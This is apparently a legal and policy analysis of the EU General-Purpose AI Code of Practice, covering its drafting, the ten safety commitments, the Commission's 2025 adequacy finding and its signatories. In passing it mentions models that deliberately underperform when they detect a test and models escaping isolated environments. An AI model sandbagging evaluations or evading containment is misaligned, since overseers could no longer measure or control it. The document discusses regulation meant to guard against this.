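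### Why the experts dropped performance indicators

Under Article 56(4), the Code should include performance indicators where appropriate. The experts were still debating these indicators in the European Commission's first draft, and its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained examples. The third draft had none, and the experts told participants not to expect any in the final Code.

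The experts explained the decision in notes to the individual measures. They thought most of the indicators were vulnerable to specification gaming, which means that a company can hit the number without achieving what it is supposed to measure. One indicator counted the engineering hours a company spent on elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do during a test. The experts thought this was unsuitable for the size and structure of many providers, and insufficient in any case. They also worried that the indicators for sharing tools and methods might create perverse incentives.

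These are good objections to the indicators they had, since a thousand hours of poor testing is still poor testing. But removing every indicator has a cost too. The AI Office has to judge each company's work on its merits, which takes more skilled staff than checking a figure. It also becomes harder to show that the Code as a whole is failing to achieve its objectives, which is one possible ground for finding it inadequate. The experts tightened the reporting commitments instead, so the AI Office receives more explanation and fewer figures that it can compare across companies. (The Commission had to deal with the missing indicators when it assessed the Code in August 2025.)

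### How external evaluation narrowed

Under the first draft, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The AI Office and suitable outside evaluators could do this testing. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, which contains the quoted wording, notes that the AI Act does not provide for such external audits.

Industry groups opposed mandatory external assessments. Project DISCO, a blog run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), complained that legislators had "explicitly rejected" them when negotiating the Act. Recital 114 partly supports this complaint, because it mentions independent external testing only as an alternative to internal testing.

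The European Commission's third draft still required signatories to obtain an outside assessment of systemic risk before release, unless they could deem the model sufficiently safe or could not find an assessor despite their best efforts. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) described this as a narrowing of the requirement and noted a grace period until November 2025.

The final chapter has no grace period, but it narrows the outsiders' task from assessing systemic risk, as in the third draft, to conducting "model evaluations". An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, while a risk assessment also considers whether the company's safeguards, security and release plans keep the risk acceptable. So a signatory can meet the final requirement without any outsider giving an opinion on whether it should release the model.

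### Other changes

Several other provisions changed during the drafting:

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale for levels of risk | Fixed and comparable across companies | Each company defines its own | Each company defines its own |
| When to reassess a model | Every six months | After material changes | After material changes, plus a six-monthly update for the most capable models |
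| Check that a company follows its own framework | Separate assessment | No separate assessment | Part of a review at least once a year |
| Security | Specific measures | A named security level, with measures as examples | A company-defined goal with a minimum, and listed measures or equivalents |
| Lighter treatment for similar models | No separate measure | Only for models derived from one already assessed | For any model shown to be about as safe as a reference model |

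The experts changed the requirements in the second and third rows twice. They removed much of this material in March 2025, after providers complained that the assessments would produce paperwork without reducing risk. They restored part of it in July, so the final chapter is stricter than the third draft on both points.

The wording on mitigations, by contrast, became looser. The third draft committed signatories to "state-of-the-art" safety and security mitigations. The final text requires "appropriate" ones, which leaves a company more room to choose a cheaper method if it can justify the choice.

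### Objections from Parliament, civil society and industry

The largest public dispute was over which risks companies must assess. Meyer traced how these risks changed over three drafts. The first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second replaced it with large-scale manipulation that threatens fundamental rights or democratic values. Both drafts also included large-scale discrimination. The third put risks to democratic processes and fundamental rights on a list for "potential consideration", and the official summary described them as risks that providers "may choose" to assess.

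In February, Benifei, who had negotiated the Act for Parliament, told a parliamentary committee that he had serious concerns about how the second draft handled the transparency of training data, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. After the third draft, he and other negotiators wrote that it had made a legal duty voluntary and that "this was never the intention" of the deal they had struck. They argued mainly that a code has no legal authority to narrow the definition of systemic risk that legislators adopted.

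Civil society groups made a similar case in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), published by the Center for Democracy & Technology. They objected in particular that child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had moved to the voluntary list. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had taken part in three of the working groups, thought the third draft moved further from the spirit of the Act on transparency and rights.

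Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told Meyer that the letter was strongly worded on the law's scope. She noted its suggestions for better wording and promised further talks before the final version. Benifei was fairly optimistic after meeting AI Office staff that the experts would reverse the changes.

The final chapter partly reversed these changes. Its signatories must list possible risks, including those to fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on examples that include discrimination, threats to democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. But each company then decides which of these are systemic risks of its model, partly by asking whether they are specific to the most advanced capabilities. A company could reasonably conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk because a much weaker model can also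 produce discriminatory text.

That satisfied Benifei and Michael McNamara, who chaired Parliament's working group on the Act. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, they acknowledged the pressure from lobbying and geopolitics but thought the experts had balanced the concerns of industry and civil society.

The industry group CCIA said that the final Code still put "a disproportionate burden on AI providers", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025). Meta refused to sign and argued that the Code went far beyond the scope of the Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The negotiators had also accused the experts of departing from the Act, but in the opposite direction.

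The experts responded in general terms in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They acknowledged difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", and called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. This assumption bears on the charge of excessive burden, because a measure that Google can easily manage may be out of reach for a small company whose model crosses the compute threshold. The experts asked the Commission to fix the threshold and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They did not suggest using common rules to keep it current.

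### The ten commitments

The third draft had 16 commitments on systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, reduced them to ten, mostly by merging them. A signatory commits to:

1. Write a safety and security framework that describes how it manages systemic risk, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and review it at least every 12 months once a model is on the market.
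2. Identify the systemic risks of each model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. Analyse each risk with model evaluations, scenarios of how harm could occur, estimates of probability and severity, and monitoring after release.
4. Decide by criteria set in advance whether the risks are acceptable, and proceed only if they are.
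5. Put safety mitigations in place that hold up against deliberate attempts to get round them.
6. Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access.
7. Send the AI Office a report on each model before release.
8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, with enough staff, money and computing power for those who have it.
9. Track and report serious incidents.
10. Keep records for at least ten years after release, and publish summaries of the framework and model reports where this is necessary to assess or mitigate risk.

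The Code's ninth commitment illustrates how much a code can add to the Act, which sets no number of days for reporting a serious incident. A signatory has two days to make an initial report if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The merger weakened at least one commitment. The third draft contained a separate promise not to retaliate against workers who report risks to the authorities. In the final chapter, non-retaliation is only one example of a healthy "risk culture". EU whistleblower law still applies, but the experts thought it left gaps and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel.

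### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

For each of the four compulsory risks, the provider itself must define risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the current model has reached, so that the provider states in advance what would concern it. The provider must then explain why its tiers keep risk acceptable and add a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider may not continue until it has reduced the risk.

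Samwald and colleagues give no example of a correct tier. The third draft's example for cyber offence was a model that can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state's cyber organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. The experts drafting the Code added that this only illustrated the format and that they did not endorse the level.

The company also has wide discretion in how it estimates risk. It may express risk as a probability and a sum of money, or with a label such as "moderate". Two companies could therefore get the same test results from equally capable models and make different decisions about release, without either breaking the Code. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but it has no common scale for judging it, because the experts removed the requirement for one in March.

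The Code's main weakness as a minimum standard is that a careless company can set its limit on acceptable risk too high. The company must still set a limit and defend it, which is a real improvement on having none. Common rules might not do much better, because a binding level of acceptable risk would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

### How thorough the evaluations must be

The Code sets stricter requirements for measuring risk than for how much risk is acceptable. Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art as research and technology that goes beyond it. The standard therefore rises as methods improve, even if nobody amends the Code, and a company can't defend weak testing by showing that other companies do the same.

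The chapter also sets conditions for the tests. Evaluators must try to draw out at least as much from a model as a realistic attacker could, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. They need enough time and computing power and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods, so a company could argue for less.

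The third draft required results reported to the AI Office to be good enough for a major machine learning conference or a leading scientific journal. The final chapter instead requires results to be accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible by others. These criteria fit safety testing better but leave more room for argument about whether a given test meets them.

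### When a company can do without outside evaluators

Before releasing a model, a signatory must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test it for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. One applies when the signatory cannot find such evaluators. It may then release the model without outside testing if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also treat the lack of outside testing as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, a company that plans ahead can easily meet these conditions if few evaluators apply.

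The second, broader exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. It applies separately to each risk. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur, and it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

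A reference model can be a model that has been through the Code's full process. It can also be any model that was on the market before the chapter was published, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A model that no outsider ever tested could therefore serve as the reference for a new one.

In the third draft, the exception covered only models a company had derived directly from an assessed model, for example by fine-tuning or compressing it. The experts wrote in the European Commission's draft that an overly broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback. The final exception no longer requires one model to be derived from the other. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging" and saw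 it as one of the ways the Code focuses on the frontier.

There is a reasonable case for the exception, because outside evaluators are scarce and their time is better spent on a model with new capabilities than on one that adds nothing to what people can already do. The company must also justify its use of the exception to the AI Office and allow for error in the comparison. But if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, and the company keeps changing its reference model, the total increase could be large before anyone outside the company examines it.

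The exception for similarly safe models also covers evaluators' access after release. For other models, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not retaliate against them for what they find, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

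### Security goals

The third draft required signatories to meet at least security level 3 (SL3) on a scale developed by the US research organisation RAND. SL3 is meant to stop well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state, as well as insiders. Signatories also had to work towards SL4 if they foresaw more capable attackers.

In the final chapter, each company defines its own "security goal", but the goal must cover insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes the latter as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That is close to the attacker SL3 is supposed to stop, so letting companies define the goal is a smaller concession than it appears. The chapter no longer expressly requires companies to work towards SL4.

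The chapter also lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, strong encryption of stored models, background checks, and isolated environments that a model cannot easily leave. A company may substitute another measure that achieves the same purpose. The final text is more specific on this point than the third draft, where the comparable lists were only illustrative.

The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing it. But as downloadable models improve, the exemption covers more closed models, and their providers then have no security duties for them under the Code. Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity but does not specify what is adequate for such a model.

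### Model reports

The model report allows the AI Office to check the other commitments. In it, a signatory must explain in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that would change. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These examples make a badly designed test easier to spot, even when the model's score is good. The signatory must also include any available reports from the outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements.

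The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send a short interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The report does not need the AI Office's approval, so the company can release the model without waiting for the office's opinion. For its most capable models, a company must send an updated report at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a better one is less than a month away.

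The public sees much less, because a signatory publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. Competitors and researchers will therefore often be unable to tell whether a signatory's testing is better or worse than average.

### How the Code compared with what companies were doing

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published two days after the Code, predicted that the Code would push the leading companies towards safer practices. The size of that effect depends on what the companies were already doing.

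*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025) is the most systematic comparison of the Code with industry practice, and covers the third draft's 16 commitments on systemic risk. For each measure under those commitments, Stelling and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and model cards, for relevant passages. They found passages from at least five companies for most of the measures, but did not try to judge whether any company would comply.

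This is decent evidence that the experts mostly built on existing ideas, and it weakens the claim that the Code was alien to the industry. It is weaker evidence about the minimum standard. A company's passage can be relevant to a measure but promise less than the measure requires, and companies don't always do what they promise in their documents. A practice found at five companies may be missing at others, and a company that publishes nothing contributes no passages. The final text also differs from the third draft on several of the most important points, including outside evaluation and the exception for similar models.

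The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compare the measures in the Code's final text with the practices of eight companies. They list a published safety framework for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Only the Anthropic and OpenAI versions predate the Code, so the other three may already reflect it. For example, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code made it a compulsory risk. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks.

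In the table below, the leading provider is a company like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind in mid-2025. The typical provider has a published framework but less outside testing, and the weakest has no published framework and releases its models for download. The entries are estimates based on public documents. The security row is the least certain because companies publish little about their security.

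| Did the Code require more than the provider was doing? | Leading provider | Typical provider | Weakest provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks, and no release if risk is unacceptable | Slightly more, mainly on manipulation | More | Much more |
| State-of-the-art evaluations with adequate time and access | Slightly more | Probably more | Much more |
| Outside evaluators before release | Little more | More, unless the model is similarly safe | Much more, unless the model is similarly safe |
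| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Probably more | More, unless the model is similarly safe | Little more, because anyone can download the model |
| Security against well-resourced criminals and insiders | Probably slightly more | Probably more | Nothing if a better model is already downloadable; otherwise more until release |
| Full, unredacted model report to the AI Office | More | More | Much more |

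## August 2025: the finding that the Code was adequate

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission issued Opinion C(2025) 5361 on the Code. It concluded that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The 2024 text of Article 56(6) also required the AI Board to assess the Code, and the Board confirmed its adequacy the same day.

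The Commission and the Board had received the final text 22 days earlier. The Board can hardly have debated it at a full meeting, since the European Commission lists one on 30 June, before the Code was finished, and the next on 24 October. The member states probably agreed in writing. In a letter to the French Senate on 18 August, the European Commission (2025) said that every member state had followed the drafting through a working group of the Board and had been able to give its views on whether the Code was adequate.

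The Commission had used the same format six months earlier for a code on disinformation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, the signatories asked for an assessment in October 2024. In February 2025 the Commission gave a favourable opinion, and a board of national regulators separately endorsed the code.

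The Commission had strong practical reasons to find the AI code adequate. If it had found the code inadequate, providers would have had binding duties the next day and no recognised way of showing that they met them. Common rules would have taken months to write and put to a vote. The Commission's AI Office was also judging the result of a drafting process that it had run, with experts it had chosen. The Commission therefore had a stake in the outcome, though this does not show that its finding was wrong.

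### How the Commission matched commitments to duties

The test in Article 56(6) is whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, so the natural method is to take each duty and look for the part of the Code that deals with it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, reports several of the Commission's matches. They concern documentation, serious incidents and cybersecurity. A companion entry covers testing. The other rows in this table follow from the text of the Code and the Act:

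| Duty | Where the Code deals with it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Transparency chapter, with a standard form; model reports add detail for models with systemic risk |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Transparency chapter, with the same form |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Copyright chapter |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Nowhere; the Commission has a separate template |
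| Model evaluation, Article 55(1)(a) | Safety and security chapter, mainly commitment 3 |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risk, Article 55(1)(b) | Mainly commitments 1 to 5 and 8 |
| Serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | Commitment 9 |
| Cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | Commitment 6 |

This kind of matching works best for narrow duties. For example, a company that meets the Code's deadlines for incident reports would clearly also meet the Act's duty to report. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk is much harder to check this way, because almost any organised process for managing risk would correspond to it in some sense.

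The Commission seems to have considered how good the Code's testing would be, as well as whether each duty had a matching heading. In its entry on testing, Digital Policy Alert notes that the Code's evaluations include adversarial testing and simulations, must be reproducible, and must inform the decision on whether a risk is acceptable. But neither entry mentions the exceptions that let a company do without outside evaluators, which are among the Code's weakest points. The Commission could have passed over them fairly easily, since Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators.

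### The missing summary of training content

The Code does not cover the duty to publish a summary of training content, although Article 56(2) lists the summary's level of detail among the issues that codes should address. The Code leaves this to a template that the Commission published on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code.

The Commission has a good answer to the objection that, on a strict reading, a code that omits a duty does not cover it. Article 53 itself says that providers must write the summary according to a template from the AI Office, so the legislators had already given the task of writing the template to that office rather than to the drafters of a code. If the experts had written their own template, providers might have faced two sets of instructions for one document. Covering the issues listed in Article 56(2) is also only an aim.

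The gap still affects signatories, because following the Code does not help them show that they have met this duty. On this point, they are in the same position as companies that rejected the Code. The European Commission told the French Senate that providers must use the template.

The Commission judged the Code together with the documents around it. That is sensible, but it could make a later finding of inadequacy less likely. If a weakness appears in the Code, the Commission can address it with a template or guidelines and argue that the duties are covered overall.

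### The missing performance indicators

Under Article 56(4), codes should contain performance indicators "as appropriate", and the experts had removed all of them. According to CADE, the Commission noted their absence but found the Code's reporting commitments, especially those on systemic risk, adequate for current implementation. BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, adds in *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (2025) that the Commission encouraged the drafters of future versions to explore performance metrics and wider reporting.

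This is legally safe, because "as appropriate" leaves the Commission to decide whether a code needs indicators. The answer is better in substance for some chapters than for others. A signatory whose model poses systemic risk sends the AI Office a full report on each model, updates and incident reports, and officials can use these to judge how well the company is doing. The transparency and copyright chapters produce far less information. A company hands over its documentation when the AI Office asks, and the AI Office would learn of a poor copyright policy mainly from complaints or its own enquiries.

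So the Commission accepted reports in place of indicators, even though there are few reports either for two of the three chapters. The suggestion of wider reporting in future versions implies that it saw the problem but did not think it serious enough to withhold approval.

### The aims of Article 56 and the evidence for them

Article 56 also sets aims for a code, such as clear objectives and due account of all interested parties. CADE reports that the Commission found the objectives clear and the Code consistent with the legal framework. The Commission also pointed to practical tools, such as the standard documentation form and the appendices on types of risk and mitigations. To show that the Code took account of interested parties, the Commission relied mainly on the drafting process. It described the Code to the French Senate as a compromise shaped by contributions from more than a thousand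 stakeholders, and said it had passed the Senate's concerns about copyright to the experts before they finished.

A wide consultation is decent evidence that the experts heard the main objections, but little evidence of whether they resolved them well. A compromise between companies and their critics can easily fall short of what the law requires on some point, so the Commission had to rely on the text of the Code to judge whether it was adequate.

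The Commission had no results to look at, because the duties did not yet apply and nobody had carried out the final commitments in full. It could judge whether the model reports would contain the right information if companies wrote them honestly, but not whether companies would be honest or whether AI Office staff could spot a weak report. The finding is best understood as a judgement about the Code's text, since evidence about how the Code works could only come later, through monitoring.

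### Covering a duty and requiring every practicable safeguard

A code can cover a duty without requiring everything that a company could reasonably do. The Code gives the example of at least 20 business days for most evaluations. To decide whether this covers the duty to evaluate models, the Commission has to judge whether a company that tests for 20 days has done a proper evaluation. It doesn't have to consider whether testers would find more in 40 days or whether the company could spare the extra time.

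Some laws do require an answer to the second question. British workplace law requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer can leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An inspector applying that standard would start from the list of available precautions and ask the employer to justify each one that is missing.

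The AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. Article 9 requires their providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Article 55 has no such phrase. Since the same legislators wrote both articles, the omission is a good reason to think they did not mean to require every feasible safeguard from model providers.

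The Code is likewise meant to help providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. In the safety and security chapter, signatories also recognise that their efforts should be proportionate to the risk. The experts could have gone further. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out that a code must address Articles 53 and 55 "at a minimum".

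The Commission probably did not consider practicability as a separate question. CADE and Digital Policy Alert both describe a comparison between the Code and the Act, and neither mentions a search for further measures that companies could take. An obvious place to start such a search would have been the Code's earlier drafts, which included work towards security against more capable attackers, a common scale for levels of risk, and outside assessment of systemic risk as a whole. At least some of the experts must have thought these measures workable when they proposed them, but the Commission could find the Code adequate without explaining why the final version left them out.

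The distinction is less sharp for model evaluations, because Article 55 requires them to reflect the state of the art. A method that leading researchers already use is usually practicable for a company with a frontier model, so a code that left it out might fail to cover the duty. The duties on mitigation and cybersecurity do not mention the state of the art. For those duties, a code could leave out useful and affordable safeguards and still be found adequate, so the August 2025 finding does not prove that the Code is as strong as it could be.

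### What the finding did not do

Several lawyers and academics have overstated the legal effect of the finding. For example, the law firm Latham & Watkins writes in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that endorsement gave the Code "general validity", but only a separate step, approval by implementing act, could have done so.

When the Code came out in July 2025, some lawyers expected the Commission to approve it. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) anticipated an implementing act that would give the Code general validity. The Commission issued an opinion instead.

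Another mistake is to say that following the Code provides a presumption of conformity, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) does. Under Chapter V, only harmonised standards and the common specifications that can replace them provide one. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains where the presumption comes from. The drafters of a standard include an annex that links each requirement to a provision of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine it. Once the Commission has cited the standard, a provider that follows it can point to a method that others have already checked, instead of defending its own approach in detail.

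Signatories of the Code get a weaker benefit. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as Crowell & Moring warned prospective signatories in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*.

The finding also has no effect on copyright law. A signatory can use the Code to show that it has the copyright policy the AI Act requires, but the European Commission told the French Senate that the Code cannot serve as a tool for complying with copyright law. A publisher can still sue a company that copied its books without permission, even if the company followed the Code.

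The Commission has since taken the same approach to a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. On 8 July 2026 it found that this code "adequately covers" the relevant duties in Article 50 of the Act, and the Board agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). This time the Commission took four weeks. *Watermarking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the second code's legal effect: adherence is not conclusive evidence and does not create a presumption, though the code has a privileged position in practice.

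### Monitoring, updates and a later finding of inadequacy

The opinion did not permanently settle whether the Code was adequate. According to CADE, the AI Office is to monitor how the Code works and coordinate updates at least every two years, so the first would be due by the summer of 2027. New technology, new risks or experience with enforcement could prompt earlier changes, much as the experts had suggested.

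Two years is a long time for a document about frontier models, because only part of the Code updates automatically. Its standard for evaluations rises with the state of the art, but its fixed content changes only by amendment. For example, if a fifth type of risk became as serious as the four compulsory ones, then until the list was amended, signatories would have to assess it only if their own process identified it.

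The Commission can also issue guidance between updates, which is much quicker because it does not have to negotiate a new text. It could explain, for example, how hard a company must look for outside evaluators before relying on the exception. But guidance cannot turn an optional measure into a commitment, whereas an update can if companies accept it. The Act does not specify whether a signatory of the 2025 text is bound by a revised one, and a company that dislikes the new version might leave the Code.

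CADE notes that the Commission's opinion does not preclude a later reassessment of the Code's adequacy. This fits Article 56(6), which requires regular monitoring. The Commission would not need a committee vote to reverse its finding, but under the current text it would first have to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. It would also need to explain what had changed. A vague statement that the risks had grown would not be very convincing, because the Commission had recently approved the same text.

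Suppose the AI Office found that several signatories had released models after superficial tests. If the Code forbids such tests, the companies have broken their commitments, and the right response is to enforce Article 55 against them. If a loose exception in the Code allows the tests, the flaw is in the Code, and the Commission would have a case for finding it inadequate. Model reports should help the AI Office tell which situation applies in each case.

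The date of 2 August 2025 in Article 56(9) may prevent the Commission from going on to impose common rules, but the opinion itself does not.

### Whether anyone could challenge the finding in court

Under Article 263 TFEU, the EU courts can annul acts of the Commission "other than recommendations and opinions". To decide whether an act can be challenged, the courts look at whether it has binding legal effects, whatever its title. In *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P, 2018), Belgium sought to annul a Commission recommendation on protecting people who gamble online. The Court of Justice held that the action was inadmissible because the recommendation was not intended to bind anyone.

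A challenger could argue that the finding on the Code does more than a recommendation because it gives signatories a real advantage. In the Commission's own view, a favourable finding frees them from having to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. The Commission could answer that the finding affects only how a company shows its compliance. Everyone has the same duties as before, and the Commission may still decide that a signatory has broken them. The Commission's position is probably stronger, though the Court has not ruled on a finding of this kind.

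The document is not an "adequacy decision", a term some lawyers have borrowed from data protection law. There, it means a binding decision by the Commission that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send data to it. The Court struck down two such decisions on transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020.

Companies and campaign groups would face a further obstacle, because they can normally challenge a general measure only if it concerns them directly. The opinion changes nothing directly for an author or a safety organisation that thinks the Code too weak. Member states do not have to meet this condition, but their representatives on the Board had endorsed the Code. The time limit is two months plus a short extension, so a direct action would have had to reach the court by October 2025.

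An indirect challenge has no such deadline. In *Fédération bancaire française* (C-911/19), the Court held in 2021 that it could not annul non-binding guidelines from the European Banking Authority but could rule on their validity if a national court asked. The same reasoning could apply to the opinion. But few national cases are likely to depend on the opinion, because only the Commission enforces Chapter V.

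A dispute over a fine is the more likely route. If the Commission fined a provider for weak safeguards, the provider could challenge the fine in the EU courts, which would have to interpret Article 55 themselves. They might conclude that the article requires more than the Code does on some point. The Commission would then struggle to maintain that the Code covers the duty, even though nobody had challenged the opinion itself.

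The courts offer very little help to people who want the Commission to reopen its finding. Under Article 265 TFEU, a private party can complain that an institution failed to address an act to it, but not if the act is a recommendation or an opinion. Parliament and the member states have broader rights. They could probably bring a case if the Commission did no monitoring at all, because Article 56(6) says that it "shall" monitor the Code regularly. The most they could expect to win is an order to carry out the assessment, and the Commission could then find the Code adequate again.

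## August 2025 to August 2026: who signed and what providers outside the Code must show

By 1 August 2025, the day the Commission found the Code adequate, 26 companies had signed it, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

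The European Commission's list had 28 names in April 2026. Eight small companies had since disappeared from it and one had joined. The Commission does not explain the changes there, but its *General FAQ* confirms that a signatory may withdraw at any time.

Most of the companies on the list probably have no model with systemic risk, so the departures probably made little difference to the safeguards on the most capable models. A withdrawal by OpenAI or Google would make a large difference. Companies without a systemic-risk model can still sign the safety and security chapter, but the Commission then expects them to specify which models they will apply it to.

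### Companies that signed in part or not at all

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that chapter but called other parts of the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). A company that doesn't sign a chapter loses the Code's benefits for the duties in that chapter, so xAI must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties.

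Meta refused to sign any part of the Code on 18 July 2025 and was still absent from the list of signatories in September 2026. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to "legal uncertainties for model developers" and to measures that he said went beyond the scope of the Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Kaplan also said the rules would throttle AI development, according to Cyber Daily.

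The Code's rules on outside evaluators lend some support to Meta's complaint about scope, but the European Commission maintains that the Code "does not impose obligations". Either way, Meta must comply with the Act but may choose how.

No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories, so DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot are all outside the Code. They have the same duties as Meta for any model they place on the EU market. What they must show depends partly on how they release the model, and many of their models are free to download.

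The European Commission's guidelines (2025) exempt open-source models from the documentation duties only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model without paying. The provider must also publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission. Meta's licence for its Llama models includes such a user threshold.

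A provider that qualifies for the exemption and is based outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so if DeepSeek released such a model in the EU, it would have to show how it meets every duty in Articles 53 and 55.

### What the Commission expects from outsiders

Article 53(4) sets the requirement to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the duties of every provider, and Article 55(2) sets it for the extra duties on models with systemic risk.

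The Act does not list the evidence a provider must supply. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects such a provider to:

- report to the AI Office the measures it has taken;
- explain how those measures ensure that it complies, "for instance" with a gap analysis, which compares them with the measures in the Code;
- report proactively, without waiting for questions, if its model poses systemic risk.

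The Commission warns that providers that do not sign the Code may receive more requests for information, and for access to evaluate their models, for as long as the models exist. It promises to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, a promise that was not in the draft guidelines, according to a comparison of the two versions in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The law firm Bristows concluded that not signing "may be more trouble than it's worth".

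The Commission justifies the extra requests by saying it will know less about how providers outside the Code comply. This is partly fair, since signatories with the most capable models send it a full report on each one. But a provider outside the Code could volunteer an equally detailed report, and the Commission would then have much less reason to treat it differently.

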